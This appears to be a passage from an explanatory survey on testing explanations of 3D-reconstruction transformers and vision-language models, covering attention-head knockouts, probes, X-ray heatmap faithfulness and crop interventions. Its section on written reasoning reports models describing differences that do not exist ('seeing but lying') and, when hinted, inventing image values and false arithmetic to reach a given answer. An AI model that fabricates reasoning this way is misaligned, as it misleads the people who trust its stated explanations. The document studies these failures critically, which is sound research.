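$$d = \frac{(x_2^\top F x_1)^2}{\lVert (F x_1)_{1:2}\rVert^2 + \lVert (F^\top x_2)_{1:2}\rVert^2}$$

The subscript 1:2 means that only the first two numbers are used. $d$ is roughly the smallest total squared movement of the two points that would make them consistent with the cameras. For example, if two identical cameras are side by side and point in the same direction, matching pixels must lie in the same row. If the rows differ by 4 pixels, the formula gives $4^2/2 = 8$. This matches the squared movement needed to align them, because moving each point by 2 pixels gives $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. The square root of $d$ is in pixels and is usually below 1 or 2 for well-calibrated cameras.

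### Disabling the heads that match points

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, studied DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 (DA3). They looked for attention heads that match patches between photographs. Heads are the parallel units of an attention layer, and each computes its own attention weights. VGGT has 24 layers that connect the photographs, with 16 heads each. For every patch of one photograph, the researchers checked whether a head gave its highest weight in the other photograph to the patch that truly matched.

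Many heads in layers 10 to 16 of VGGT matched points between views. The researchers also trained a probe for each layer, a small separate network that predicts $F$ from the layer's activity. The probes' predictions improved abruptly around layers 13 and 14, just after the matching began. DA3 showed a similar pattern in its middle layers, while DUSt3R matched points from its first decoder block.

This is only a correlation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention patterns alone don't establish which parts of a network drive its output, and that researchers have to intervene to find out. Bratulić and colleagues therefore disabled the strongest matching heads in four ways.

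| Knockout | What the researchers set to zero |
|---|---|
| Whole head | All of the head's attention |
| Image map | Attention from a patch to the entire other photograph |
| Block | Attention to the matching patch and its surroundings, a square of 5 by 5 patches |
| Patch | Attention to the matching patch only |

As controls, they intervened in random early and late layers. They used computer-rendered objects, for which they knew every match exactly, and calculated $F$ from the camera positions that the damaged network predicted.

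In VGGT and DA3, disabling the matching heads raised the Sampson distance so much that Bratulić and colleagues consider the models to have failed completely. Disabling four heads in a single layer of VGGT was enough to increase the error substantially, whereas the early and late layers hardly mattered. The smaller knockouts showed the same pattern with smaller errors. In DUSt3R, the early layers also mattered, as expected given its early matching.

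DUSt3R also produced invalid camera positions in 72 per cent of cases under the two largest knockouts. Bratulić and colleagues count these as failures but report errors only for the valid cases. The valid cases are probably the least damaged, so the reported errors understate the harm from the knockouts and are hard to compare with VGGT's.

### What a collapse can establish

A network's performance can collapse because it has lost a particular function, or because the remaining layers receive activity unlike any in training. The second problem is similar to that of unfamiliar filler in pixel-removal tests. A good control would cause the same amount of disruption in the same place without removing the matching. Intervening on random early and late layers doesn't achieve this, because the middle layers may be sensitive to any damage.

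*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes a better control, for a network that processes images and text. The researchers disabled heads that carry information from an image region to the related word, then disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. Disabling the selected heads had a larger effect. The equivalent control in VGGT would be to disable heads in layers 10 to 16 that match points poorly.

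The patch knockout is the best evidence that matching itself matters, since it leaves the rest of the head's attention in place. But the researchers chose these heads because they give the matching patch their highest weight, so setting that weight to zero removes an unusually large part of their output. Removing the same amount of attention from non-matching patches would be a fair comparison. The experiments are strong evidence that the networks need these heads to estimate camera positions, but weaker evidence that they need them for matching. Bratulić and colleagues say the heads may also do other things.

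A knockout with almost no effect is just as hard to interpret. In *Understanding multi-view transformers*, Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025) found four heads in DUSt3R that gave most of their weight to the same few patches, whichever patch they were processing. These patches might have stored the relative camera position for the whole image. When the researchers blocked attention to them in the second decoder block, the predicted 3D points barely changed. They take this as a sign that the patches don't store the camera position.

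However, they tested only one pair of photographs, of a hydrant, and their analysis shows that DUSt3R's first block had already computed the rotation between the cameras, so the knockout may have come too late. Other heads may also have compensated, as other neurons probably did in the melanoma classifier. *VGGT-Prime* (2026) reports that the global attention heads of such networks are partly redundant.

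Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Ω*, built a successor to VGGT in which a quarter of the global layers exchange information only through a few summary tokens per photograph. This caused no measurable loss, while changing all the global layers caused a considerable one. Because they trained the network with the new layers in place, the result, as with ROAR, shows what a network can learn to do without, not what the original VGGT relies on.

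### Matches for patches that nobody can see

Bratulić and colleagues also covered parts of one photograph with white patches. About half of the heads that had matched a covered spot still gave their highest weight to the right place, even though a patch now hid it. VGGT's camera estimates became only slightly worse, while two methods that match visible points did clearly worse.

The researchers say that VGGT hallucinates the missing matches using learned priors. Some of this may have a simpler explanation, because the cameras were only 10 to 25 degrees apart and the visible surroundings of a covered patch almost determine where it must be. Either way, the term "matching head" describes where a head's attention goes, and several kinds of computation could direct it to the correct location, possibly without comparing the contents of the two images.

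VGGT needed some evidence to succeed. When the researchers arranged identical bottles or vases in a circle, it could still use shadows to tell them apart. It failed when the lighting was symmetrical, as did the classical methods.

### Reading the network layer by layer

Probing can show the order in which a reconstruction develops, which is hard to learn from knockouts. Stary and colleagues trained probes throughout DUSt3R's decoder to predict 3D points. Each probe received the activity of only one patch, so it could not solve the task on its own by comparing patches.

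The shape of the first view was largely readable before the decoder began. The patches of the second view then moved into position, which took one block for the hydrant but several for two chairs photographed from opposite sides. The layers that connect the photographs shifted the patches visible in both, and the layers that work within one photograph then moved the remaining patches into line with them. The share of correct matches rose from about 40 per cent to over 60 per cent in the first six blocks. Early blocks confused a chair's two armrests, but later blocks distinguished them.

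Such results depend on the probe. Stary and colleagues got much clearer shapes from a five-layer probe than from a linear one. In *RoMa-Ω*, Nordström, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that directly comparing patch features from the late layers of VGGT-Ω and similar networks gave poor matches, but a small trained model recovered good matches from the same features. When information becomes harder to read from a layer, the layer may therefore have stored it in another form.

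A probe may also read information that has no effect on the output. Suppose one layer of the cow classifier encodes the time of day, and the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe could read the time perfectly, but changing it in that layer would never change the label.

VGGT outputs a confidence for each pixel's depth and 3D position, but none for its camera positions. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested it on 903 difficult pairs of photographs from the HardMatch benchmark, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. VGGT's camera estimates were badly wrong for 34.9 per cent of the pairs. They trained a linear probe to predict these failures from VGGT's internal activity, tested it on kinds of image left out of its training, and then applied it to two other datasets without retraining.

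The table shows how well each score separates failures from successes, on the same scale as for the LiDAR detections, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Photographs and type of failure | VGGT's confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| HardMatch, all pairs | 0.797 | 0.935 |
| HardMatch, the half with the highest confidence | 0.699 | 0.900 |
| Landmarks, rotation wrong by over 15° | 0.906 | 0.975 |
| Indoor scenes, rotation wrong by over 5° | 0.587 | 0.795 |
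| Indoor scenes, rotation or direction of movement wrong by over 15° | 0.636 | 0.442 |

A classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs reached only 0.777 on HardMatch, so the network contains a warning sign that is missing from its outputs. Srinivasan and Nordström suggest that the last part of VGGT, which calculates the cameras, discards it, but they did not test this by intervening in the model.

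The probe may partly detect difficult pairs rather than VGGT's own errors. Another network, π³, had the same outcome as VGGT on 81 per cent of pairs. Testing the probe only on pairs where one network fails and the other succeeds would separate these possibilities. A probe trained on HardMatch also does worse than guessing on the data in the last row of the table, where most errors concern the direction between two very close cameras. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached 0.910. An engineer could use such a probe to reject unreliable results, but it wouldn't explain what caused them.

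### Finding the odd one out

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, compared such networks with people. Each trial has two images of the same object from different viewpoints and one image of another object, and the task is to pick the image of the other object. The objects include chairs, cars and abstract shapes without names. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

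None of the networks had learned this task, so Bonnen and colleagues used the confidence that VGGT outputs with its depth estimates. They gave it the images two at a time, expecting lower confidence for pairs that showed different objects. Suppose the confidence is 8 for images 1 and 2, 5 for images 1 and 3, and 4 for images 2 and 3. The pairs that include image 3 have the lowest average confidence, 4.5, so image 3 counts as VGGT's answer. The margin between the matching pair and the others is $8 - 4.5 = 3.5$.

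On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from equal performance to a lead of about nine points for VGGT. DINOv2, the image network that VGGT builds on, scored only 28.5. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers compared features that DINOv2 computed for each image separately, while VGGT processed the images in pairs. They also tested DUSt3R, its successor MASt3R, and π³, but only VGGT reached human accuracy, so they limited the remaining analyses to it.

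VGGT's margin also predicted which trials people found difficult. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by margin. Human accuracy rose from 63.0 per cent in the group with the smallest margins to 92.5 per cent in the group with the largest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83.

To analyse reaction times, they determined each trial's "solution layer", the first layer at which VGGT's features gave the right answer in that layer and all later ones. If the features point to the wrong image up to layer 9 and to the right one from layer 10 onwards, the solution layer is 10. People took 3.2 seconds on average in the fastest group of trials and 4.2 seconds in the slowest. The correlation between reaction time and solution layer was 0.80.

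These high correlations describe averages over many trials. After accounting for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between solution layer and reaction time was only 0.159, apparently calculated from individual trials. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it explains about 2.5 per cent of the remaining variation. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the same trials may simply be hard for both people and VGGT. Two similar chairs seen from very different angles, for example, would be difficult for almost any method. People also move their eyes back and forth between the images, while VGGT runs through the same 24 layers on every trial.

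### The same heads, different behaviour

Knockouts provide evidence about what a network relies on, and the odd-one-out task shows whether it succeeds and fails where people do. According to Bratulić and colleagues, DUSt3R depends on heads that match points, much as VGGT does, yet it did not reach human accuracy in the shape task. Taking its answers from its confidence may have been a poor method, but relying on matching heads still doesn't guarantee human-like results.

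VGGT's agreement with people does not show that it uses a human method, just as similar accuracy on sparse point clouds did not. Bonnen and colleagues displayed attention maps from layer 15, in which attention from a point on one object went to the same part of that object in the other view. This layer lies within the range where Bratulić and colleagues found strong matching. Disabling the heads that do this matching during the shape task, and comparing the result with disabling equally many other heads in the same layers, would show whether VGGT needs them to find the odd one out. Testing whether people's errors change in a similar way would still require an experiment on people, for instance one that hides the parts they need to match.

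Agreement with people is also a poor substitute for a test of reliability. VGGT's depth confidence predicted human difficulty well in the shape task, but on HardMatch it scored only 0.665 at detecting wrong camera positions. The tasks differ, since HardMatch pairs always show the same scene, but an engineer who trusted this confidence because it agrees with human judgement would miss many of the network's failures.

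## Vision-language models: testing heatmaps and stated reasoning

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can offer two kinds of explanation: a heatmap of its attention weights for the image, and written reasoning produced before its answer. If a model reports an enlarged heart on an X-ray, a doctor might see a bright area over the heart, or read that the heart takes up more than half the width of the chest.

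Heatmaps and stated reasoning can both misrepresent what produced a model's answer. An attention heatmap shows where a layer gets its information but not what later layers do with it. The stated reasoning is more text from the same model, which can describe a picture convincingly even when the picture had little influence on its answer.

### Attention maps of chest X-rays

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether heatmaps from medical vision-language models point to the evidence behind the models' answers. The study covered the original MedGemma and two versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when a question is reworded, one in five layers and the other in all 34. It also included LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose one. For comparison, it used Grad-CAM maps of DenseNet121 and ResNet50, two ordinary classifiers trained on chest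 X-rays.

The first test measured how much the attention overlapped with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities on 637 X-rays, and with control boxes elsewhere. The second used radiologists' exact outlines in 643 cases. For the third, the researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches (8 by 8 for Qwen3-VL), covered one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. With the finer grid, this takes 256 runs per X-ray. They then compared this occlusion map with the attention map. Only the third test measures faithfulness. The first two measure human alignment, where a mismatch can come from the model or the map.

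Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model failed at least one test, while the classifiers passed all three. The evidence that the vision-language models failed is stronger than the evidence that the classifiers passed.

The control boxes in the first test matter because abnormalities are not spread evenly over an X-ray. If a map highlights the same central area on every X-ray, and 70 out of 100 lesions lie partly in that area, the map overlaps with 70 per cent of them by chance. The control mirrors each lesion's box onto the other side of the chest. If the map overlaps with 69 of the mirrored boxes, it has done almost no better on the real lesions. Random boxes would be a weaker control because many would land in dark corners outside the body. The map might overlap with only 40 of those, and comparing 70 with 40 would make a useless map look informative.

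The original MedGemma's attention had lower coverage for the true boxes than for any of the controls. Coverage was 0.037 for the true boxes, 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.048 for random boxes of varying size and 0.052 for random boxes far away. The fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

The results for the outlines are less clear, because they don't separate DenseNet121 from the tuned versions of MedGemma. The original MedGemma's attention peaked inside the outline in 7.2 per cent of cases and the fully tuned version's in 42.9 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for DenseNet121. Sadanandan and Behzadan stress that no vision-language model's map had more than 22 per cent of its total inside the outline, but DenseNet121's map had only 20.9 per cent there. The results do separate DenseNet121 and the tuned versions of MedGemma from LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL, whose attention almost never peaked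 inside the outline.

The table shows the results of the occlusion test. The first column is the rank correlation between attention and the effect of covering each patch. The other two show how much of each map fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

| Model | Correlation | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
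| MedGemma, fully tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Qwen3-VL's attention maps would mislead a doctor most, because the model has the largest share of attention on the abnormality, yet covering the abnormality accounts for very little of the total effect. MedGemma has the opposite problem, since the marked region matters more to its answers than its attention suggests. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but 99.1 per cent of its answers stay the same without the image, so it makes little use of the image that a map could explain.

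The negative correlations are small, and on another set of X-rays the three MedGemma versions had slightly positive correlations of 0.053 to 0.061. This suggests that attention hardly predicts which patches matter, rather than that it points to the wrong ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation when they covered patches with other fillers, but their test, like any that covers one patch at a time, can miss redundant evidence.

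The third test was different for the classifiers. Their evidence comes from an insertion test, in which DenseNet121's map had an area under the curve of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This difference of 0.024 is statistically significant, but it is no larger than the biggest difference among the vision-language models. The claim that the classifiers passed where the vision-language models failed therefore needs a direct comparison of their occlusion maps.

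A model can also use the right region without having a trustworthy heatmap. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, doesn't expose the attention needed to make one, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered either the box drawn by radiologists or a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect than covering the random area on one dataset, but on the other the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

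An attention map may still identify a large area of the image that the model needs, even if the map's sharpness is no guide to reliability. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied three families of general-purpose models. They found a correlation of only 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. But masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. To interpret this drop, one has to compare it with the effect of masking a random 30 per cent of patches.

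### Mistakes in the text and wrong crops of the image

Some models zoom in on part of the image while they reason, and the enlarged crop becomes part of the explanation. Readers will naturally assume that the answer is based on this crop. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, giving two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, questions about small details in large photographs.

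They intervened in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o, another vision-language model, inserted one mistake into the written reasoning. In the second, they kept the text but replaced the crop with a different part of the photograph. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two benchmarks. The last row is for a model that Liu and colleagues trained to choose better crops.

| Model | Mistake in text: V* Bench | Mistake in text: HR-Bench 8K | Wrong crop: V* Bench | Wrong crop: HR-Bench 8K |
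|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −9.00 | −1.05 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −3.16 | −1.64 | −0.55 |
| Trained for better crops | −17.80 | −16.88 | −3.66 | −1.66 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, a wrong crop caused no statistically significant changes. Replacing the crop with random noise or masking the relevant object gave similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning.

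However, inserting a mistake into the reasoning is a stronger intervention than replacing the crop. Suppose the question is about the colour of a distant cyclist's helmet, and the reasoning includes "the helmet is red". The inserted mistake has to support one of the wrong options, so it might change "red" to "blue", which practically gives the model that option as the answer. Replacing the crop with a piece of road only removes evidence. The model still has the original photograph, and any text written after the crop may already state what the crop showed. The result is good evidence that the final answer doesn't depend on having the right crop, but the crop may have helped the model write the text. A fairer test would show a crop with a blue helmet and have the model rewrite everything that follows it.

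Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with a second measurement, in which they gave GPT-4o only the crops and asked it to answer the question. On V* Bench, Pixel-Reasoner's crops were sufficient in 41 per cent of cases, although its own answers were correct in 87 per cent. So in at least 46 per cent of cases, Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly even though its crops were not enough for GPT-4o to do so. People who checked the crops agreed with GPT-4o's judgement about 91 per cent of the time.

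Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards models for zooming in but not for choosing a useful crop. They rewarded crops from which another model could answer correctly, giving a larger reward for smaller crops. The share of sufficient crops on V* Bench rose to 76 per cent. When they left out the preference for small crops, the model learned to select the entire photograph as its crop, usually twice.

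Yet a wrong crop still lowered this model's accuracy by only 3.66 points on V* Bench, and did not lower it significantly on HR-Bench 8K overall. Its crops had become much better evidence for the answer, but the answer did not depend on them very much. Similarly, training a classifier to produce approved heatmaps can improve the heatmaps more than it changes the classifier's decisions.

### Correct attention and a wrong description

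Written reasoning is easier to check when the researcher knows exactly what the model should describe. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 12 models to find the differences between two versions of a photograph. Their benchmark contains 2,000 pairs with one difference and 1,000 pairs with two to five. Each difference is an object that has changed colour, disappeared or moved.

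For the pairs with one difference, the models answered separately whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0 per cent of the easy pairs and 22.8 per cent of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's contradictions fell from 23.0 to 12.2 per cent as the pairs got harder. This was because it missed more of the differences and so consistently called more of the pairs identical (90.1 per cent of the hard ones).

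For the other pairs, each model first stated the number of differences and then described that many. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5 per cent for the number, but only 58.3 per cent of its descriptions matched a real difference. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying".

The counting score is weak evidence that a model sees the differences. If a pair has $m$ differences and the model reports $n$, it scores $1 - |n-m|/m$, or zero if that is negative. Given how many pairs have two, three or more differences, a model that always answered "three", whatever the images showed, would score between 69 and 77 per cent. Asking a model to describe as many differences as it reported also encourages it to invent some.

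Lv and colleagues distinguish two failures by comparing the model's text with heatmaps. In "perceptual blindness", the model pays almost no attention to the changed object, and its answer seems to be a guess. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the model attends to the right object but its text describes the wrong change, such as a chair moving when it has changed colour. They interpret the second failure as a rationalisation that overrides the model's perception.

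That interpretation assumes too much about attention. A bright area over the chair in the heatmap doesn't show that the network registered the chair's colour correctly. If the network misclassified the new colour as a movement, the text would faithfully report that error. One could train a probe to read the chair's colour from the network's internal activity, then change that activity to see whether the description changes. A dissociation would be much more convincing if the probe found the right colour but changing the activity had no effect on the description.

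Another of their experiments, which gave models hints about the answer, provides clearer evidence of rationalisation. In the examples they describe, a model given a target answer invented values from the picture and did false arithmetic to reach it, so the hint explains the result better than the written calculation does.

Lv and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by strengthening attention to the image, weakening some of the later processing, and favouring words that depend on the highlighted regions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised the share of correct descriptions from 29.5 to 33.7 per cent. The gain suggests that weak use of the image was part of the problem, but because the result combines all three changes, it's unclear which of them helped.

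### Diagnosing false alarms on construction sites

A vision-language model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why these models report that an excavator might hit a worker who is standing well away from it. The model may fail to recognise the worker or the excavator. It may recognise both but fail to register the distance between them. Or it may register the distance but still answer "hazard" because it has learned to associate workers and excavators with danger. The first problem calls for better object recognition, the second for better spatial training, and the third for a change in how the model uses the distance when it decides.

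Zhou edited photographs of construction sites to separate the three. Each of the 355 scenes had one version without a worker, one with a worker far from the excavator, and one with the same worker close to it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to answer HAZARD or SAFE. The table shows how often they answered HAZARD and their average scores. A score above zero favours HAZARD.

| Scene | Qwen: HAZARD | Qwen: score | InternVL: HAZARD | InternVL: score |
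|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11.0% | −0.79 | 100% | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 76.1% | 0.69 | 100% | 8.03 |
| Worker close | 84.8% | 1.31 | 100% | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving the worker close to the excavator raised it by another 0.62. For InternVL, the increases were 3.26 and 1.03. Both models therefore responded to distance, but adding the worker had two to three times as large an effect. Even without a worker, InternVL's score was high enough that it answered HAZARD.

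Removing the worker changed most of Qwen's answers, which doesn't fit a failure to recognise objects. To test whether the models encoded the worker's distance, Zhou trained probes to tell near workers from far ones, then tested the probes on new scenes. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the probes scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own answer scores. The networks contained more information about the distance than their answers reflected, which supports the third explanation.

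Interventions inside the networks did not reveal a single part responsible for the false alarms. Disabling eight attention heads in Qwen that responded differently to near and far workers narrowed the gap between the two scores by about 11 per cent, while disabling eight control heads had almost no effect. But the scores for distant workers did not fall, so the false alarms remained. Disabling other heads or individual neurons did not selectively remove them either.

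Zhou had more success with a correction that shifted Qwen's internal activity away from HAZARD only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then correctly cleared 57.5 per cent of the scenes with distant workers, up from 21.7 per cent, and still flagged 77.5 per cent of those with close workers. Requiring a higher score for HAZARD would have cleared only 35.5 per cent at the same detection rate. This confirms that the information in the network can improve the decision, although using it required an outside probe trained on labelled scenes. The correction did not change any of InternVL's answers.

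The diagnosis is less certain for unedited photographs. Zhou tested Qwen on 140 of them, each showing a worker and an excavator. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 dangerous scenes but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe ones. The probe trained on edited scenes scored 0.52 on these photographs, hardly better than guessing. Qwen may have encoded the distance in a form that this probe couldn't detect, or it may not have encoded it. The evidence from unedited photographs therefore doesn't fully support Zhou's claim that better spatial encoding is unlikely to reduce false alarms.

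The models gave one-word answers, and Zhou did not test heatmaps or written reasoning as explanations. A heatmap would probably highlight the worker and the excavator whether they were close together or far apart, which would look reasonable. Even a faithful occlusion map would highlight a distant worker, because removing the worker lowers the score. An engineer could easily conclude from this that the model was using the worker's position. If the model's written reasoning described the worker as "too close to the excavator", the engineer might conclude that the model could not estimate distances and pay for more spatial training. Moving the same worker around the same scene, by contrast, reveals how little the distance affected the output.
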